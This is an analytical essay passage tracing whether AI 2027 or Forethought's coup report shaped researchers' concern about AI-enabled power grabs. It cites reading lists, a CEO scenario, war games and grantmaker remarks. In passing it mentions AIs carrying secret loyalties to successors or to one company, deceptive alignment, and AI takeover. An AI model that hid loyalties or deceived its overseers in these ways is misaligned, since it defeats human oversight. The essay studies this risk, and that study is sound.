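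A reviewer can pick up an idea from a draft or contribute one, so the acknowledgements don't show who influenced whom. The two works came out in the same month, yet their texts overlap a lot. Both the "Power grabs" passage and the report describe AIs that pass a secret loyalty to their successors and a President who claims the army's AIs because he is commander-in-chief. Both also warn that a new dictator could replace even his own supporters.

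Forethought's ideas more likely influenced the scenario than the other way around. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were writing a whole report on coups, while Kokotajlo's team had to cover everything from chip production to treaty verification. The team also relied on Forethought for other subjects. For example, it refers readers to a Forethought analysis of how fast a robot economy could grow, which it says it basically agrees with.

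The "Power grabs" passage ends with a link to Forethought's coup report for further analysis. The link appears in a July 2025 copy of the scenario, but the team most likely added it after the scenario's release on 3 April, because the report wasn't public then.

AI 2027 and Forethought's report came out so close together that a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. If forum posts about coups had doubled between March and June 2025, either work could equally well have been the cause. It would help to look at people who encountered only one of them. Most of the millions who watched the film about AI 2027 had probably never heard of Forethought, so a new fear of coups among them would be good evidence of the scenario's influence. But the feedback that the film's producers have described shows no sign of such a fear.

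### Who borrowed from whom

The best citation evidence comes from the CEO scenario of October 2025 and from Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours. Both take more of their argument from Forethought than from AI 2027:

| | From Forethought | From AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Futures Project, CEO scenario** | Much of the analysis, plus feedback from all three authors of the coup report | The company, its AIs, the timetable and the Oversight Committee |
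| **80,000 Hours, guide** | Its author, its account of coups, several historical examples and the first item on its reading list | Possibly the committee in its illustrative story |

The AI Futures Project says it drew "heavily" on the Forethought report for the CEO scenario. Alex Kastner wrote the scenario in a training programme for new safety researchers. He used the world of AI 2027, where a company already had superhuman coders and the government was already nervous, so he could go straight to the plot against the government. In this case, Forethought clearly influenced the AI Futures Project's argument, and AI 2027 helped turn that argument into a story.

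The introduction to the CEO scenario also calls the extreme concentration of power in the Oversight Committee a "less-than-desirable component" of the earlier ending. The team evidently thought this still needed saying six months after publication.

Hadshar's reading list is stronger evidence against the scenario's influence, because AI 2027 isn't on it. Under power grabs, the list starts with the Forethought report, followed by a podcast interview with Davidson and then Kastner's story. 80,000 Hours made the film about AI 2027, so it can hardly have overlooked the scenario. It has also updated the list since, adding Kokotajlo's 2026 interview about Plan A. Most likely, 80,000 Hours sees AI 2027 as a story about how fast AI might advance and escape control, and recommends other works on power concentration.

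A footnote in the guide supports the same conclusion. Hadshar names six organisations that have researched the problem or taken an interest in it, including Forethought, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The AI Futures Project isn't among them. She doesn't claim the list is complete, but she had reviewed AI 2027 and would have known about the committee.

Her own illustrative story, however, looks a lot like AI 2027. In 2029 the US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development under a classified "Oversight Council" of officials and company executives. Apex AI, the leading company, gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company get their way on every major decision without having to seize the council, because their AIs draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

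The forced merger, the fear of China, the mixture of officials and executives and the name all have counterparts in AI 2027. Hadshar had read a draft, so some borrowing seems likely, whether or not she was aware of it. But the danger in her story is different. Her council's AIs quietly favour one company, which is much closer to Forethought's idea of secret loyalties, whereas the AIs in AI 2027 obey the committee and the danger is what its members will order. A joint board is also a fairly obvious thing to invent for a story in which a government takes over private companies.

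There is less evidence elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote its own scenarios about advanced AI and got informal feedback from the teams behind existing projects, including AI 2027. It also drew on its own staff, its senior fellows and a panel of outside experts. Asking the AI 2027 team for comments does not mean that the think tank adopted that team's view of who ends up in charge.

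One specialist outlet, AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers*, did list concentration of power as one of three risk factors that AI 2027 highlights, along with deceptive alignment (AIs that only appear to share their developers' goals) and races between countries. Its subscribers are the kind of people whose priorities this section examines, and they got a plainer statement of the problem than most newspaper readers did. Axios reported that AI 2027 "created waves among AI researchers", but didn't say what the researchers were reacting to.

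### What researchers say moved them

No AI safety researcher appears to have said publicly that AI 2027 made them take human power grabs seriously. Those who have written about the risk give other reasons for their concern or no reason at all.

Before AI 2027 came out, Davidson had argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. When his report appeared, he called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

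A grantmaker at Coefficient, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, comes closest to describing a change of mind. After Hadshar's guide came out, the grantmaker wrote that extreme power concentration seemed at least as great a risk as AI takeover, and wasn't sure the field had been right to focus historically on misalignment. They hoped to see ten times as many people usefully working on power concentration by 2027, and offered funding to those who wanted to switch to it. This matters more than most testimony because the grantmaker can fund research. But the grantmaker thanked Hadshar and didn't mention AI 2027.

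The absence of testimony isn't strong evidence against the scenario's influence, because a story may influence people without their noticing. Lifland told AXRP that a danger feels "more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument. Someone who read AI 2027 in early April and the coup report in May might credit the report for her concern, even though the story had made her readier to believe it.

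For that to happen, she would have had to notice the committee. Lifland's own plot summary on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, would not have helped her do so. He described the committee's vote on whether to slow down, the switch to safer AIs and the deal with China, but not the power the committee holds afterwards.

The war games may have been a better way to reach specialists. The team says it has run more than 30, with players including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Each four-hour game has room for 8 to 14 people, which makes roughly 240 to 420 places. The AI Futures Project reports that in some games governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. A researcher who has played that company's chief executive, with a superhuman AI and nobody to stop him, may remember the experience longer than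 a passage in an appendix. The team says many players found the exercise helpful, but it hasn't published anything on whether the games changed which risks they worry about. It could find out easily by surveying players before and after each game.

AI 2027 could have had an important effect on the small field working on power concentration without visibly influencing a mass audience. Suppose it persuaded one in every 100,000 of its first million visitors to work on the problem. Those ten people would make up a quarter of a field of 40, but they would be too few to show up in a survey of the general public. These numbers are invented for illustration.

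### Other explanations

Forethought did several things likely to increase concern among researchers. It published a long report and recommended specific measures to companies and governments, and Davidson explained the argument on a popular podcast. According to 80,000 Hours, Forethought also runs a form for people who want to work on the problem, and some of them can get funding or mentoring. AI 2027 offered less help with acting on this particular worry, since its website sends interested readers to general courses and fellowships in AI governance.

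Other writers were approaching the subject from economics. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments will have less reason to care for citizens whose work they no longer need. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Hadshar relies on both, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cite *The Intelligence Curse* in their notes. A researcher could have come to worry about a small ruling group from either work without reading about coups.

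President Trump's expansive use of executive power in 2025 and Musk's role in his government may also have made an American power grab easier to imagine.

Changing views about alignment could also have shifted attention toward coups. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AI takeover at 50%, and the chance of human takeover at 10% if AIs don't take over. The overall chance of human takeover is then 0.5 × 10% = 5%, a tenth of the chance of AI takeover. If she becomes more hopeful about alignment and lowers her first figure to 25%, the chance of human takeover rises to 0.75 × 10% = 7.5%, nearly a third of the chance of AI takeover. She now has good reason to give coups a larger share of her attention, although she has learned nothing new about them. It is unknown how many researchers have become more hopeful about alignment, and many have become more worried about it.

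There is also a tactical reason to talk about coups. Davidson has suggested that if the evidence of misalignment is too weak to make the world slow down, the risk of coups might be more convincing and achieve many of the same goals. Somebody who still worries mainly about misalignment could talk more about coups because that argument persuades politicians more easily. To the extent that people do this, the growth in discussion overstates how much their beliefs have changed.

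Some people may have the opposite motive, to sound less worried in their public writing than they are. Hadshar warns that publicity about power concentration could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble to seize power before somebody else does. She suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" in place of "power grabs".

### With and without the scenario

If the AI Futures Project had never published AI 2027, Forethought's report would still have appeared in April 2025, and Davidson would still have promoted it. Hadshar would probably still have written her guide, perhaps with a different illustrative story. The CEO scenario would not exist in its present form, and many people outside the field, who read about AI-enabled coups only briefly and only because of AI 2027, would not have come across the idea at all.

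If AI 2027 had come out but Forethought had never studied coups, the scenario's "Power grabs" passage would probably have been less detailed. Kastner would have lacked his main source, and Hadshar would have lacked the research behind much of her guide. For people who work on the problem, losing this research looks worse than losing AI 2027.

AI 2027 therefore didn't originate the concern. Among safety researchers, it seems mostly to have coincided with a rise in concern that Forethought did more to cause. Outside the field, it spread the idea widely but in a weakened form, because so many retellings left out the committee. The claim about origins is the best supported because it rests on dated documents. The claim about researchers rests largely on what they cite, and it could be overturned by a handful of their own accounts of how they came to work on coups.
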